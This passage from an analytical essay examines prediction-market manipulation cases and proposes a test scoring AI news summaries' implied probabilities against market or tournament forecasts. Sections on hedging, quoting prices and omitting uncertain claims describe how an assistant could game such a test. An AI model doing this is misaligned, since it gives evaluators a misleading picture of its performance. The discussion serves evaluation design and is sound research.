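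Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, describes what followed. Strangers emailed him to ask for a correction, politely at first. Someone then circulated a fake screenshot in which he appeared to agree that Israel had intercepted the missile. A man who had bet on the contract offered another journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report. In a series of messages, a person calling himself Haim mentioned Fabian's parents and neighbourhood, said Fabian was about to cost him $900,000, and counted down the minutes Fabian had left to change the story.

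The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the threats frightened Fabian enough to at least consider revising the report, but he went to the police and left it as it was. Polymarket condemned the harassment and said it had banned the accounts involved. Fabian worries that another journalist might accept the money.

If he had given in, the article and the market's resolution would both have been wrong but would have agreed, so an assistant that checked one against the other would have found no problem.

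In November 2025, someone altered a map of the war in Ukraine that Polymarket used to settle bets. The map showed a Russian advance in Myrnohrad that had not happened, according to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. A bet on whether Russia would take the town by mid-November paid out, and the advance was then removed from the map.

The map belongs to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. The institute apologized for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) but did not mention betting. According to Responsible Statecraft, a member of the institute's staff apparently made the edit. The timing is suspicious, but there is no public proof that whoever made the edit had placed a bet or was helping someone who had.

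The evidence that settles a bet can also come from a physical instrument. On 6 and 15 April 2026, the temperature reading at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris jumped in the evening and quickly fell again. Several new Polymarket accounts won large bets on the temperature on those days, according to DL News. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting on each day was more than double the usual volume for Paris temperature contracts that month. Météo-France, the national weather agency, inspected the station and filed a criminal complaint for tampering. Its suspicion is well informed, but no court has yet found that tampering occurred.

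Informed traders can't correct this kind of manipulation by betting against it, because the manipulator's bet wins. If traders had known that someone was about to alter the Myrnohrad map, the right price for the "Russia takes the town" contract would have been close to a dollar. An assistant that reported a 95% chance that Russia would take the town would have been wrong, even though 95% was a good forecast of whether the contract would pay out.

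### Five-minute Bitcoin bets

These three cases don't show how common such tampering is. The best measurements come from a contract unrelated to news. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract on whether Bitcoin's price would end a five-minute period at or above where it started. Someone who holds the contract can buy or sell Bitcoin just before the period ends to tip the result.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) looked for signs of this on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The increase was almost four times as large when the bet was close to even, which is when a small push is most likely to change the result. In those close periods, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within the next ten seconds. If traders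 had been reacting to real news, the price should have stayed at its new level.

Dai and colleagues then picked out the 10% of periods with the most unusual trading in the last ten seconds. When that trading went against a side with a 90–100% chance of winning, the side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. Some of this difference is expected, because a large late price move will change the outcome of some bets whatever caused it.

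Dai and colleagues identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. In the suspicious periods, these accounts made $8.2 million while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The 821 accounts broke even the rest of the time. Dai and colleagues chose them because they had profited in the suspicious periods, so the profits alone don't prove intent.

A change in the rules provides stronger evidence. In August 2026, weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and it soon set the averaging period to the last 60 seconds. Pushing the price during only the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price a sixth as much. The late surges in trading largely disappeared. The 921 accounts studied made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in an equally long period after it. Accounts picked for past profits usually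 do worse later, and some traders may have switched to new accounts, but neither explains why the surges on Binance also faded.

A longer bet was also harder to manipulate. Late trading on Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price.

US law requires regulated exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The Bitcoin figures don't apply directly to most news contracts, which don't settle on a price that traders can move by trading. But a contract that settles on one reporter's post, or on a map at a particular minute, has the same weakness as one that settled on a single Bitcoin price.

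### Safeguards and what they cost

A company that wants its assistant to quote market prices can make manipulation harder, but each safeguard also makes the assistant slower to reflect real news.

The company could quote only markets that are expensive to move. It should judge this by how much it would cost at that moment to shift the price by, say, 5 points. Total trading volume is a poor substitute, because a market may have traded heavily last month and have almost no offers now. If the company set the minimum at $10,000, a manipulator would need about 600 times as much money as Rasooly and Rozzi spent per real-money market on average.

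Such a rule would also exclude many prices that nobody had manipulated, because many markets on wars and epidemics have little trading. New markets usually start small, so the assistant would have no price to quote in the first hours of a story, even if the few traders were right. The rule wouldn't have excluded Théo's market, which was one of the largest ever. Smart and colleagues suggest limiting the size of orders or of traders' budgets. That would have reduced his influence, but it would also have kept much of the information in his private poll out of the price.

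Averaging the price over time protects against brief manipulation. If someone raises a price by 10 points for an hour, a 24-hour average moves by only 0.4 points. But the average also responds slowly to real news. If news raises the chance of a ceasefire from 20% to 95%, the average would still be 23% an hour later and would take more than nine and a half hours to pass 50%. Market prices usually reflect such news within minutes, so an assistant that used the average would lose most of the advantage markets have over tournaments.

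Averaging prices over a shorter period causes less delay but only protects against briefer manipulation. Averaging worked well for the Bitcoin contract because the manipulation lasted only seconds. No practical averaging period would have helped with the Manifold markets, where three-quarters of the manipulated price change remained after a week.

A price that combines several exchanges can still be manipulated. If it is the median of three prices, a manipulator has to move two of them. But traders who see different prices for the same contract buy on the cheaper exchange and sell on the more expensive one, which can spread a false price as well as correct it. Polymarket's Bitcoin contract settled on a price that combined many exchanges. Dai and colleagues point out that it was still vulnerable, because this trading keeps the exchanges' prices close together, so a large enough push on one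 exchange can move the combined price.

The median price across exchanges also can't change until a second exchange reacts to the news. Many stories have only one market, or have markets on several exchanges that use different deadlines and definitions of a deal. Combining prices from such mismatched markets wouldn't give the probability of any one event.

A tournament forecast is a useful check because nobody can move it by spending money on shares. If Polymarket gives a ceasefire 70% and Metaculus gives it 45%, the assistant has a reason to look more closely. The check is weaker if the forecasters took their numbers from Polymarket, and it works badly just after news breaks, when a large gap most likely means that traders have read the news and the forecasters haven't updated yet. An assistant that waited for the two numbers to agree would avoid repeating some false prices, but it could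 also still be telling users that a ceasefire was unlikely hours after the governments had signed one.

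## A test that scores the wording of a summary against a forecast aggregate

The rewriting experiments compare a summary with its source, while the forecasting tests score probabilities that models give when asked. Neither shows whether an ordinary news summary leads readers to a reasonable probability. A direct test would be to ask readers of the summary how likely an event seems, then compare their answers with a market price or a tournament forecast.

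Nobody appears to have published such a test of AI-written news. Prophet Arena and Nel's KalshiBench both ask models directly for probabilities, though Prophet Arena already gathers news reports and selects heavily traded Kalshi events, according to the University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI*. A researcher could build the test from existing parts, mostly from work on intelligence analysts, forecasting tournaments and financial markets. Nobody has tried these parts together, so the design may have faults that only a trial would reveal.

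### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

The closest precedent used reports written by people. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, wrote 99 questions based on forecasts that US intelligence analysts had expressed in words in 41 reports. They had the questions posted on a market inside the intelligence agencies, where staff bet points on the answers. Five experienced analysts who had not used the market for these questions then read the reports and gave the probability that each report implied. They were told to "consider only what is written in the analytical product".

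The probabilities inferred from the reports were 42 percentage points away from the outcomes on average, compared with 30 for the market. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, doubts that this measured the accuracy of the reports. The readers had stated their own forecasts before reading, and these correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they later inferred. Mandel concludes that the study had in effect compared the market with five individual analysts.

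The correlation probably overstates the problem. For an unlikely coup, a reader's own forecast and the report's would both be low even if the reader had set aside personal opinion. Stastny and Lehner's check avoids this by comparing people who read the same report. A reader's own forecast and inferred probability fell on the same side of the group's average 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if there were no influence. That suggests readers' own opinions had some influence on the probabilities they inferred, though the check doesn't measure how large the differences were.

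Readers can also come away from a text believing something different from what they think it implies. In one case, a reader started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and ended at 25%. Readers revised in the opposite direction from the report's forecast 37 times, and 32 of those revisions brought them closer to the outcome. These readers seem to have learned more from the facts in the reports than from the authors' conclusions. Anyone testing news summaries should therefore ask readers what they believe after reading, since they will act on those beliefs.

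### The procedure

The test would have six steps:

1. Choose open questions. Each needs written rules, a deadline, and either a price that would be expensive to move or a tournament forecast with many forecasters. The prices should be spread fairly evenly between about 10% and 90%, and no single event should supply many of the questions.
2. Freeze the evidence. Save the articles and the price at the same minute.
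3. Hide the price. Remove market odds from the articles and turn off the assistant's web search.
4. Ask for a summary. The prompt might be "What's the latest on the ceasefire talks?" and should not mention probability. Repeat it in several new sessions, because the wording will vary.
5. Collect implied probabilities. Assign readers at random to see the summary, the articles or nothing at all, then ask each of them the contract's exact question.
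6. Compare the answers with the aggregate straight away, and with the outcome once the question resolves.

Freezing the price matters because later prices are more accurate. In Dominus's analysis of ForecastBench, prices on the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for prices from ten days earlier. In Stastny and Lehner's study, each report's questions were posted 13 to 237 days after it was published, so the market price could reflect news that the report's authors didn't have.

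Hiding the price requires some judgement. The *Financial Times* article on the US–Iran talks reported that Trump put the odds at 50/50. That should stay in because he is involved in the talks, but a line about Polymarket's odds should come out. The group that reads the articles should see the same edited versions.

Readers also need the contract's deadline and definitions. On 23 May, contracts that could all be described as "a US–Iran deal" had prices from 8% to 84%. If readers answered a less specific question than the one traders were pricing, the difference would count as an error in the summary.

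Some heavily traded contracts are still unsuitable for the test. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that sports prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but differed sharply from how often the outcomes actually happened in the last ten minutes. Parlays, which pay only if several events all happen, carried an extra markup. The test should leave out parlays and contracts that are about to expire.

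### How words become numbers

The simplest way to convert words to numbers is to use an official scale. ICD 203, a directive for US intelligence analysts, sets out seven approved probability terms, each with a numerical range. Mandel suggests researchers could use the midpoint of each range. This makes sense for writers who follow the directive, but a news assistant isn't bound by any scale, and its readers have probably never seen one.

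Researchers have also built scales from studies of how people interpret these words. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used a scale that includes these entries:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20–30% |
| Possible | 40–55% |
| Likely | 55–70% |
| Very likely | 80–90% |
| Certain | 90–100% |

The ranges don't overlap because Eikema and colleagues wanted to choose a phrase for a known number. Converting a phrase back into a number is harder. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) cites an older study in which people read "likely" as anything from 30% to 80%. Whole reports can be just as ambiguous. In Stastny and Lehner's study, readers differed by 50 points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers.

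Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, therefore represent each phrase as a spread of probabilities. They showed hedged answers to factual questions to about ten speakers of each of seven languages and asked for the lowest and highest confidence each answer could convey. The average range for English was 39–61%, and some people's ranges for the same answer did not overlap. Japanese speakers gave the most confident phrases lower values than speakers of other languages, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least confident phrases higher ones. A table built for English would give inaccurate scores to summaries in those languages.

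A small trained model can convert wording into a number with little compute. Tao, Yeh and colleagues trained one on human ratings in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). Its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. But they had discarded ratings far from the average for each confidence level, keeping only about 12,800 of 50,000. The 7-point error was therefore measured against ratings that largely agreed with one another, and the error for a typical reader would be larger.

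All these tools also deal with phrases such as "I guess the answer is", which show how sure a speaker is. News text often changes how likely an event seems without using any such phrase. For example, "One delegation disputes the timetable" contains no hedge, but it makes a signing sound less likely. The test therefore has to give readers the entire summary.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* set out the underlying idea in 2024. It defines a reader as a function that takes a text and a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. A text is calibrated only for a particular reader, so the same summary could be well calibrated for diplomats and badly calibrated for everyone else. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, now a very old model, by rewarding it when a reader of its text gave the correct answer a high probability. They could do this because their questions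 were factual and had already been answered. Whether governments will sign a ceasefire isn't known yet, so the test has to use the market price instead of a correct answer.

### People or a model as the reader

Human readers are slow and expensive. With 100 questions, five assistants and 16 readers per text, the test would need about 11,200 responses, including those for the articles and from the group that reads nothing. A model judge could replace most of the readers if its answers matched theirs closely enough.

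The evidence on model judges is mixed, and news is harder for them to judge than short answers. Eikema and colleagues rated how decisive 100 short answers sounded and found a rank correlation of 0.92 between their ratings and GPT-5's. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, tested whether model judges could tell whether summaries of BBC articles were faithful. Across eight languages other than English, the best method averaged 74.9% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Judging faithfulness is a different task from estimating a probability, but this result is a good reason to check a judge in each language against people's answers to a few hundred summaries.

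A judge's training may also affect its probabilities, because the data covered the event or made one outcome of such negotiations seem much more likely. Researchers could replace the countries and leaders in a sample of summaries with invented names. If the judge's probabilities changed much, they would partly reflect its training data about those countries. Human readers also have prior beliefs and personal habits in judging probability, but random assignment spreads both evenly across the groups. In Lehner and colleagues' study, two people who read the same documents differed by 9 points on average.

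The score also depends on how researchers combine readers' answers. Suppose two people read "a deal is likely", one concludes 30% and the other 80%, and the market is at 50%. Their average is 55%, which looks nearly perfect, with a squared gap of 0.0025, but neither reader believes 55%. Squaring each reader's gap before averaging gives 0.065, because this method penalizes disagreement between readers. Stastny and Lehner tried both methods and got essentially the same results, but the choice matters for a test of wording, since vague wording is one of the faults it should detect. Researchers should publish both numbers.

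### How much of the gap comes from the article

In the invented ceasefire example, the assistant wrote that the governments were "about to sign" when the market was at 50%. Suppose readers of the summary give a signing 85% on average and readers of the article give it 60%. If $s$ is the summary's implied probability, $r$ the article's and $a$ the aggregate, then

$$s-a=(s-r)+(r-a)$$

The left side is 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35. Rewriting accounts for 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 of it, and the article for the other 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Most of the gap came from the assistant, so choosing a better article would not have fixed it. This test measures certainty distortion in percentage points, whereas the rewriting experiments judged which of two texts sounded surer.

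The parts can also cancel out. If the article implied 30% and the summary implied 50%, the summary would match a market at 50%, even though the assistant had made the event sound 20 points more likely than its source did. The assistant might have had good background knowledge or just been lucky. The total alone would not show that it had departed from its source.

The squared gap can't be divided between the assistant and the article in the same way. The total is 0.35² = 0.1225, but the squares of the two parts add up to only 0.0725. The remaining 0.05 is twice the product of the parts and can't be attributed to either one alone. It is therefore better to report the parts in points, with their signs, and use the squared gap only to rank assistants.

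A summary exactly as certain as its article would have a squared gap of $(r-a)^2$, or 0.01 in this example, which is a useful baseline. Dominus recommends publishing a similar baseline for ForecastBench, the score a forecaster would get by repeating the price in the prompt. An assistant whose squared gap is usually smaller than the article's would be correcting its sources, and one whose gap is usually larger would be adding error.

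Both parts depend on $r$, so an error in measuring it makes one part look too large and the other too small. If the people who read the article happen to be pessimists and put the chance of a signing at 55%, rewriting seems to add 30 points and the article only 5. If individual readers' estimates typically vary by 20 points, averaging 16 of them reduces the typical error to 5 points.

The test understates the effect of rewriting when readers already follow the story. If they give their earlier opinion a weight of $w$ and the text a weight of $1-w$, the measured effect is $(1-w)$ times its true size. With $w=0.2$, a difference of 25 points would look like 20. This makes assistants seem better than they are on famous stories, but it can't create an effect where none exists.

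The article and the market may differ through no fault of the reporter, since traders may know something the reporter didn't, or may be wrong. Readers may also be responding more to the headline than to the article. The researchers could have another group read only the headline, and ask the same model for its own forecast in a separate session. With enough questions, they could then see whether a summary's implied probability moves with the headline, the full article, the model's forecast or the price.

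### Why an imperfect price can still rank assistants

The market's 50% is only an estimate, so it may seem strange to grade a summary by it. But a fair ranking of assistants does not require the price to be exactly right. Write the aggregate as $a=p+e$, where $p$ is the true probability and $e$ is the aggregate's error. The expected squared gap is then

$$E[(s-a)^2]=E[(s-p)^2]-2E[(s-p)\,e]+E[e^2]$$

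If the error averages zero and is independent of the summary and of the true probability, the middle term is zero, leaving the summary's true squared error plus $E[e^2]$. The $E[e^2]$ term is the same for every assistant tested on the same questions.

For example, suppose prices are typically 10 points off, which adds 0.01 to every score. An assistant that is typically 5 points from the truth gets 0.0125 instead of 0.0025, and one that is 20 points away gets 0.05 instead of 0.04. Both scores are too high, but the difference between them is still 0.0375.

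Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, developed this idea so that organizers of forecasting tournaments could score forecasters immediately. In data from a large geopolitical tournament, their method was competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions. Finance has a similar problem, because nobody can observe a share's true volatility (how much its price tends to vary). Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, showed that some common measures of error can distort a comparison of forecasts when the stand-in for volatility is noisy, even if it is unbiased, and identified which measures preserve the ranking.

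Squared error preserves it, as the formula shows, but absolute error may not. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a summary that implies 100% will be 0.30 away from the outcome on average, while one that implies the correct 70% will be 0.42 away. A test that used absolute error against outcomes would therefore reward assistants for exaggerating.

An event's outcome, counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, is an unbiased estimate of its true probability, since the outcomes of events with a 70% chance average 0.7. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) likens a tournament scored by outcomes to golf, where the lowest score wins and every player faces the same challenge. In the long run, the difference between two players' scores shows who estimates probabilities better, even though nobody knows the true probabilities.

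### Prices need fewer questions than outcomes do

Outcomes are an unbiased but very noisy measure of an event's true chance. When the true chance is 50%, the outcome is always 50 points away from it. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which a noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time in a 50-question tournament.

The same calculation works for summaries. Suppose the true chance is 50% on every question, and one assistant's summaries always imply a probability 5 points too high while another's are always 10 points too high. The expected difference between their squared errors is 0.0075, but the measured difference on a single question is $0.0075-0.1e$, where $e$ is now the error of whatever the test uses as the answer.

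| What the test compares summaries with | Typical error | Random variation in the difference, per question | Questions needed to rank the two correctly 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 50 points | 0.05 | about 120 |
| Unbiased prices | 10 points | 0.01 | about 5 |

With 50 questions, scoring against outcomes would put the worse assistant ahead about 16% of the time. Scoring against the price needs about 1/25 as many questions, because the number required grows with the square of the noise. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (Holzmann, 2021) makes the same argument for financial forecasts. A suitable proxy reduces the variance of the difference between two scores, which makes a real difference easier to detect.

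Five questions would not be enough in practice. Real assistants exaggerate on some stories and understate on others, so a few questions might not be typical. Prices for related contracts also tend to be wrong together, so ten contracts on the same ceasefire with different deadlines provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Even so, a test with 100 varied questions could rank assistants with reasonable confidence on the day it ran. Scoring by outcomes would need more questions and a longer wait. In the study with the 50-question example, the average time between forecast and resolution was 38 days.

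### When the ranking fails

The argument fails if the price has a consistent bias. With a bias of $b$, the test ranks summaries by how close they come to $p+b$ instead of $p$. By Le's estimates, a political contract at 70 cents on Kalshi a few days before closing may correspond to a true chance of about 83%. If so, a summary that implies 72% has a squared gap from the price of 0.0004, while one that implies the correct 83% has a squared gap of 0.0169. The test would rank the worse summary higher every time, and adding questions would make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

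This is a familiar problem in finance. Nagata and Oya (2012) point out in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic* that a standard stand-in for volatility is probably biased in practice. Correcting the price with past data would help if the bias were stable, but Le's estimates varied considerably between kinds of political contract.

Forecasting tournaments offer another option. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) notes that Witkowski and colleagues recommended averaging many people's forecasts and pushing the average away from 50%. Their evidence suggested that this was close to unbiased. It would partly counter the tendency of political prices to sit too close to 50%, but we don't know how large the push should be for breaking news.

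The ranking can also fail if the assistant has seen the price. For example, if prices are typically 10 points from the truth, an assistant that repeats the price will outrank one that never sees it but is typically 5 points from the truth.

| Assistant | True squared error | Score against the price |
|---|---|---|
| A, repeats the price | 0.0100 | 0 |
| B, makes its own estimate | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

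A gets a perfect score, although its true squared error is four times B's. The formula's middle term is no longer zero, because A has the same errors as the price. Training a model on market prices could cause a weaker version of the same problem even if the current price is hidden, because the model may learn traders' usual biases.

Hiding the price does not guarantee that the summary is independent of it either, because traders and reporters follow the same news. When Trump posted that an agreement with Iran was "largely negotiated", the post pushed prices up and shaped the coverage. If traders overreacted, a summary that overreacted in the same way would have matched the price and scored well.

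Checking against outcomes is the best protection against all of these failures. Researchers could publish a ranking based on prices first, then one based on outcomes once enough questions had resolved. If an assistant did well on the first and badly on the second, they would have reason to suspect copying, a biased price or an error that the assistant shared with traders. A few dozen outcomes would reveal only large discrepancies, so the check would have to run for months.

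### Hedging everything

An assistant could try to avoid a bad score by writing "this could go either way" about every story. This would score very well if most of the questions had prices near 50%, so the test needs questions with a wide range of prices.

Suppose half the events have a 20% chance and the other half 80%, and that prices are correct. If an assistant always leaves readers at 50%, the average squared gap between readers' estimates and the prices is 0.09. If it exaggerates, leaving readers at 5% and 95%, the average squared gap is 0.0225.

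Once outcomes are known, a standard formula shows why the exaggerator does better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses it to interpret models' forecasts. It splits the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score}=\text{calibration error}-\text{discrimination}+\bar y(1-\bar y)$$

Discrimination measures how far the outcome rate in each group of forecasts is from the overall rate, $\bar y$. The last term depends only on how often the events happen, which here is half the time.

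| Assistant | Calibration error | Discrimination | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always implies 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Implies 5% or 95% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |

The hedger has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so anyone publishing the results should report both figures. They should also report the score of a hypothetical assistant whose readers always estimate an event's probability at the average price. An assistant that can't beat this baseline gives its readers no useful information about which events are more likely.

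Eikema and colleagues' score doesn't quite work as a ready-made check, because a model can score well by hedging every answer equally. They measure whether a model's hedges match its own confidence, which they estimate by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree. They group answers by confidence, average the match within each group, and then average across groups. A perfect score is 1, and they describe 0.5 as the score for hedging unrelated to confidence. That is correct for a model that always sounds certain, but if the groups cover the whole range from 0 to 1, a model that always sounded 50% sure would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. Ordinary models scored about 0.52 because they nearly always sounded certain. Training raised the best one to 0.79, not far above what constant hedging could achieve.

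### Quoting the price

An assistant with web search could find the market and write "traders put the chance at 50%". Most readers would then answer about 50%, and the squared gap would be close to zero. That answer might be helpful, but the score would not show how well the assistant words a story that has no market.

Removing odds from the articles prevents the assistant from quoting them. To detect subtler influence, researchers could plant a false price. The assistant would summarize the same articles in two sessions, one with an added line saying that traders gave the ceasefire a 30% chance and the other with a line saying 70%. Readers would see only the summaries. If their estimates differed by 40 points between the two summaries, the assistant would be following the price completely. A 10-point difference would mean that it was giving the price about a quarter of the weight.

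Running the test with search turned on would also be useful, since that is how people use assistants. As with ForecastBench's paired runs, the difference between scores with and without search would show how much of an assistant's performance depends on finding a number to repeat.

### Leaving out the uncertain claim

Omission is the hardest form of evasion to detect. An assistant could describe the venue, the delegations and the history of the conflict without indicating whether a deal was likely. If the researchers scored only the claims in each summary, the assistant could skip the most difficult questions without losing points.

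Human authors select their claims too. Lehner and colleagues studied 14 published forecasting documents and found that the writers tended to leave out obvious forecasts and describe events they thought likely, which distorted some measures of accuracy. The researchers imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster who considers 100 events but reveals only ten forecasts, all close to 75%. The average absolute error would be at least 0.37 however skilled the forecaster was. An assistant could instead score better by mentioning only events that were almost certain.

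The remedy is to fix the list of questions before any assistant writes a summary, and to ask readers every question even if the summary doesn't mention it. Readers who find nothing relevant will rely on what they already believed. Suppose the group that read nothing gives the ceasefire a 30% chance and the market is at 50%. An assistant that omits the subject will have a squared gap of about 0.04, while one that leaves readers at 60% will have a squared gap of 0.01. Refusals are scored the same way, because a reader who receives no answer also keeps their earlier opinion.

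This check fails when the public's prior belief is close to the price, because an assistant that says nothing then scores well. Readers should also mark whether the text helped them answer, and the results should show how many questions each assistant covered. An assistant that was accurate on 95 of 100 questions might score about the same as one that was accurate on the 40 it chose to discuss, but only the first would be much use to someone following the news.

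## Which standard of confidence an assistant should follow

This test would show how far summaries are from an aggregate, but not whether assistants should try to match one. Developers and broadcasters have published rules on how sure an assistant should sound.

### What the published rules ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, treats calibration as part of honesty. Claude should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even when that conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. It should not convey a belief with more or less confidence than it actually has, so the standard is the model's own confidence.

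The constitution also tells Claude not to create false impressions through selective emphasis, and to volunteer information the user would probably want. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, which are statements Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. If Claude writes "The *Financial Times* reports that the two sides are edging closer", it asserts only that the newspaper reported this.

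OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which it rewrote in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the document as organized around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about.

In the previous year's more detailed version, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to be forthright about its confidence and to clarify uncertainty whenever needed. It also said that deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding is a form of lying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older wording is probably still a fair guide to what the company wants.

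The new Spec drops most of the detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to what people prefer, which could affect how models convey uncertainty. A model that treats sounding sure as a matter of style may sound surer for users who like confident answers. But under the Spec's defaults, the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

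OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. In its own tests of the parts that concern text, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. Those scores cover the whole range of rules, so they are a poor measure of how well the models express uncertainty.

The broadcasters' rules are specifically about news. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, a companion to the EBU and BBC study, Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025) list four parts of a good answer: accuracy, context, a clear distinction between opinion and fact, and sourcing. Under context, they ask the assistant to "accurately convey the level of certainty that is warranted". They call an answer's tone over-confident when it sounds surer than the facts available to the assistant justify.

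The entry gives two examples. ChatGPT, in its own voice, called Marine Le Pen's situation "a turning point in French politics", and Perplexity said that Donald Trump was not only starting a trade war but had already escalated it. Both statements assess events rather than forecast them, so neither assistant could have used a market price to decide how confident to sound. The toolkit has no entry for an under-confident tone, although its checklist for context includes the appropriate level of uncertainty.

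### When the article and the odds disagree

The US–Iran talks of 23 May 2026 are a useful test. The *Financial Times* reported that the two countries were "edging closer" to an agreement, while Polymarket traders put the chance of an announcement by the end of the month at 84%. The published rules are general, so applying them to this case takes some interpretation.

Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should treat both the article and the price as evidence and express the confidence it has after weighing them. It doesn't have to adopt the 84% figure if it thinks that is too high. It can also attribute the account to the newspaper, but if it has good reason to think this will mislead the user, it should add what it knows.

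Under OpenAI's rules, a model that has found the 84% figure has a reason to mention it, because omitting it could materially change what the user understands. The rules don't require the model to agree with the figure.

Several of Yezza and colleagues' entries apply here, although they do not mention prediction markets. One requires fidelity to sources, so an assistant should not turn "edging closer" into "very likely" while still citing the *Financial Times*. They apply this strictly, faulting ChatGPT for saying that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience" when its source suggested that he lacked "preparation". Another entry covers false balance, so an assistant should not present the article and the market price as equally reliable if one is much weaker evidence.

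A third entry warns against citing interested parties without disclosing their interest. Its examples are answers that relied on the Kremlin and the chip company Nvidia. Traders have a financial interest in the events they price, and the mediators who said the talks were going well also had an interest in them.

### Four versions of one summary

Suppose a user asked for the latest on the talks at 10:27 p.m. in Washington that evening. An assistant might follow any of these standards:

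- Source fidelity, the standard that a summary should be exactly as certain as its sources. "The *Financial Times* reports that the United States and Iran are edging closer to an agreement. President Trump puts the odds at 50/50."
- The model's own calibrated judgement, which in this invented case is 45%. "The United States and Iran are making progress in talks mediated by Pakistan. I think an announcement by the end of May is slightly less likely than not, because Tehran has not said it accepts the terms."
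- Wording matched silently to an aggregate. "The United States and Iran are making progress in talks mediated by Pakistan. Washington will very likely announce an agreement or a longer ceasefire by the end of May."
- The aggregate quoted as one source. "The *Financial Times* reports that the two countries are edging closer to an agreement, and President Trump puts the odds at 50/50. At 10:27 p.m. Washington time, Polymarket traders gave an 84% chance of an announced agreement or ceasefire extension by 31 May, but with only about $21,000 on offer, a small trade could have moved that figure."

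Source fidelity is the easiest standard to check, since anyone with the article can compare it with the assistant's answer. But it protects readers only if the assistant chooses a good source. Polymarket's false entry about a finished deal may have been faithful to the propaganda site it came from.

Only the second version estimates the chance of an announcement when the story has no market and the article gives no odds. It relies on ordinary assistants' forecasts, which may be inaccurate or contradict one another.

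The third version reads most like ordinary news. "Very likely" corresponds to 80–90% on the scale that Eikema and colleagues used, so it translates the price fairly. The fourth version is much longer, but it lets a reader look up the contract and see how little money was behind it.

No announcement had been made by 30 May, so the third version would have looked worst in hindsight. The fourth would have given the same mistaken estimate, but with a reason to doubt it. One event is not enough to rank the standards, because events with a true 84% chance still fail to happen about one time in six.

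### Why match an aggregate at all

An assistant that is faithful to its source repeats the source's overstatements as well as its doubts. Headlines have little room for qualifications and tend to sound certain. When CNBC wrote in a headline that two candidates for mayor of Los Angeles "will advance", a faithful summary would have been just as overconfident. If a good estimate was available, it seems perverse for the assistant to ignore it.

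Readers also use the news to make decisions, many of which depend on a probability. For example, a traveller with a ticket to the Gulf might lose $200 if she cancels now, but $1,000 if she is caught there when fighting resumes. She should cancel if the chance of fighting is above 20%. If the chance is 40% but an optimistic summary leads her to think it is 10%, she will keep the ticket, and her expected loss will be $400 instead of $200. A summary that quoted each diplomat accurately might not have helped her, because she would still have had to turn their statements into a probability.

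Matching an aggregate may also be better than relying on the model, since most entries on ForecastBench did significantly worse than the market price.

There is also a case for doing this without mentioning the exchange, because that keeps the answer short and avoids advertising a betting company. A weather app that gives a 70% chance of rain doesn't name the models behind it, and most users wouldn't want it to. But users know that the app is giving them a forecast, and they find out the next day whether it rained. Someone who reads "Washington will very likely announce an agreement" in a news summary may think that officials or reporters said so.

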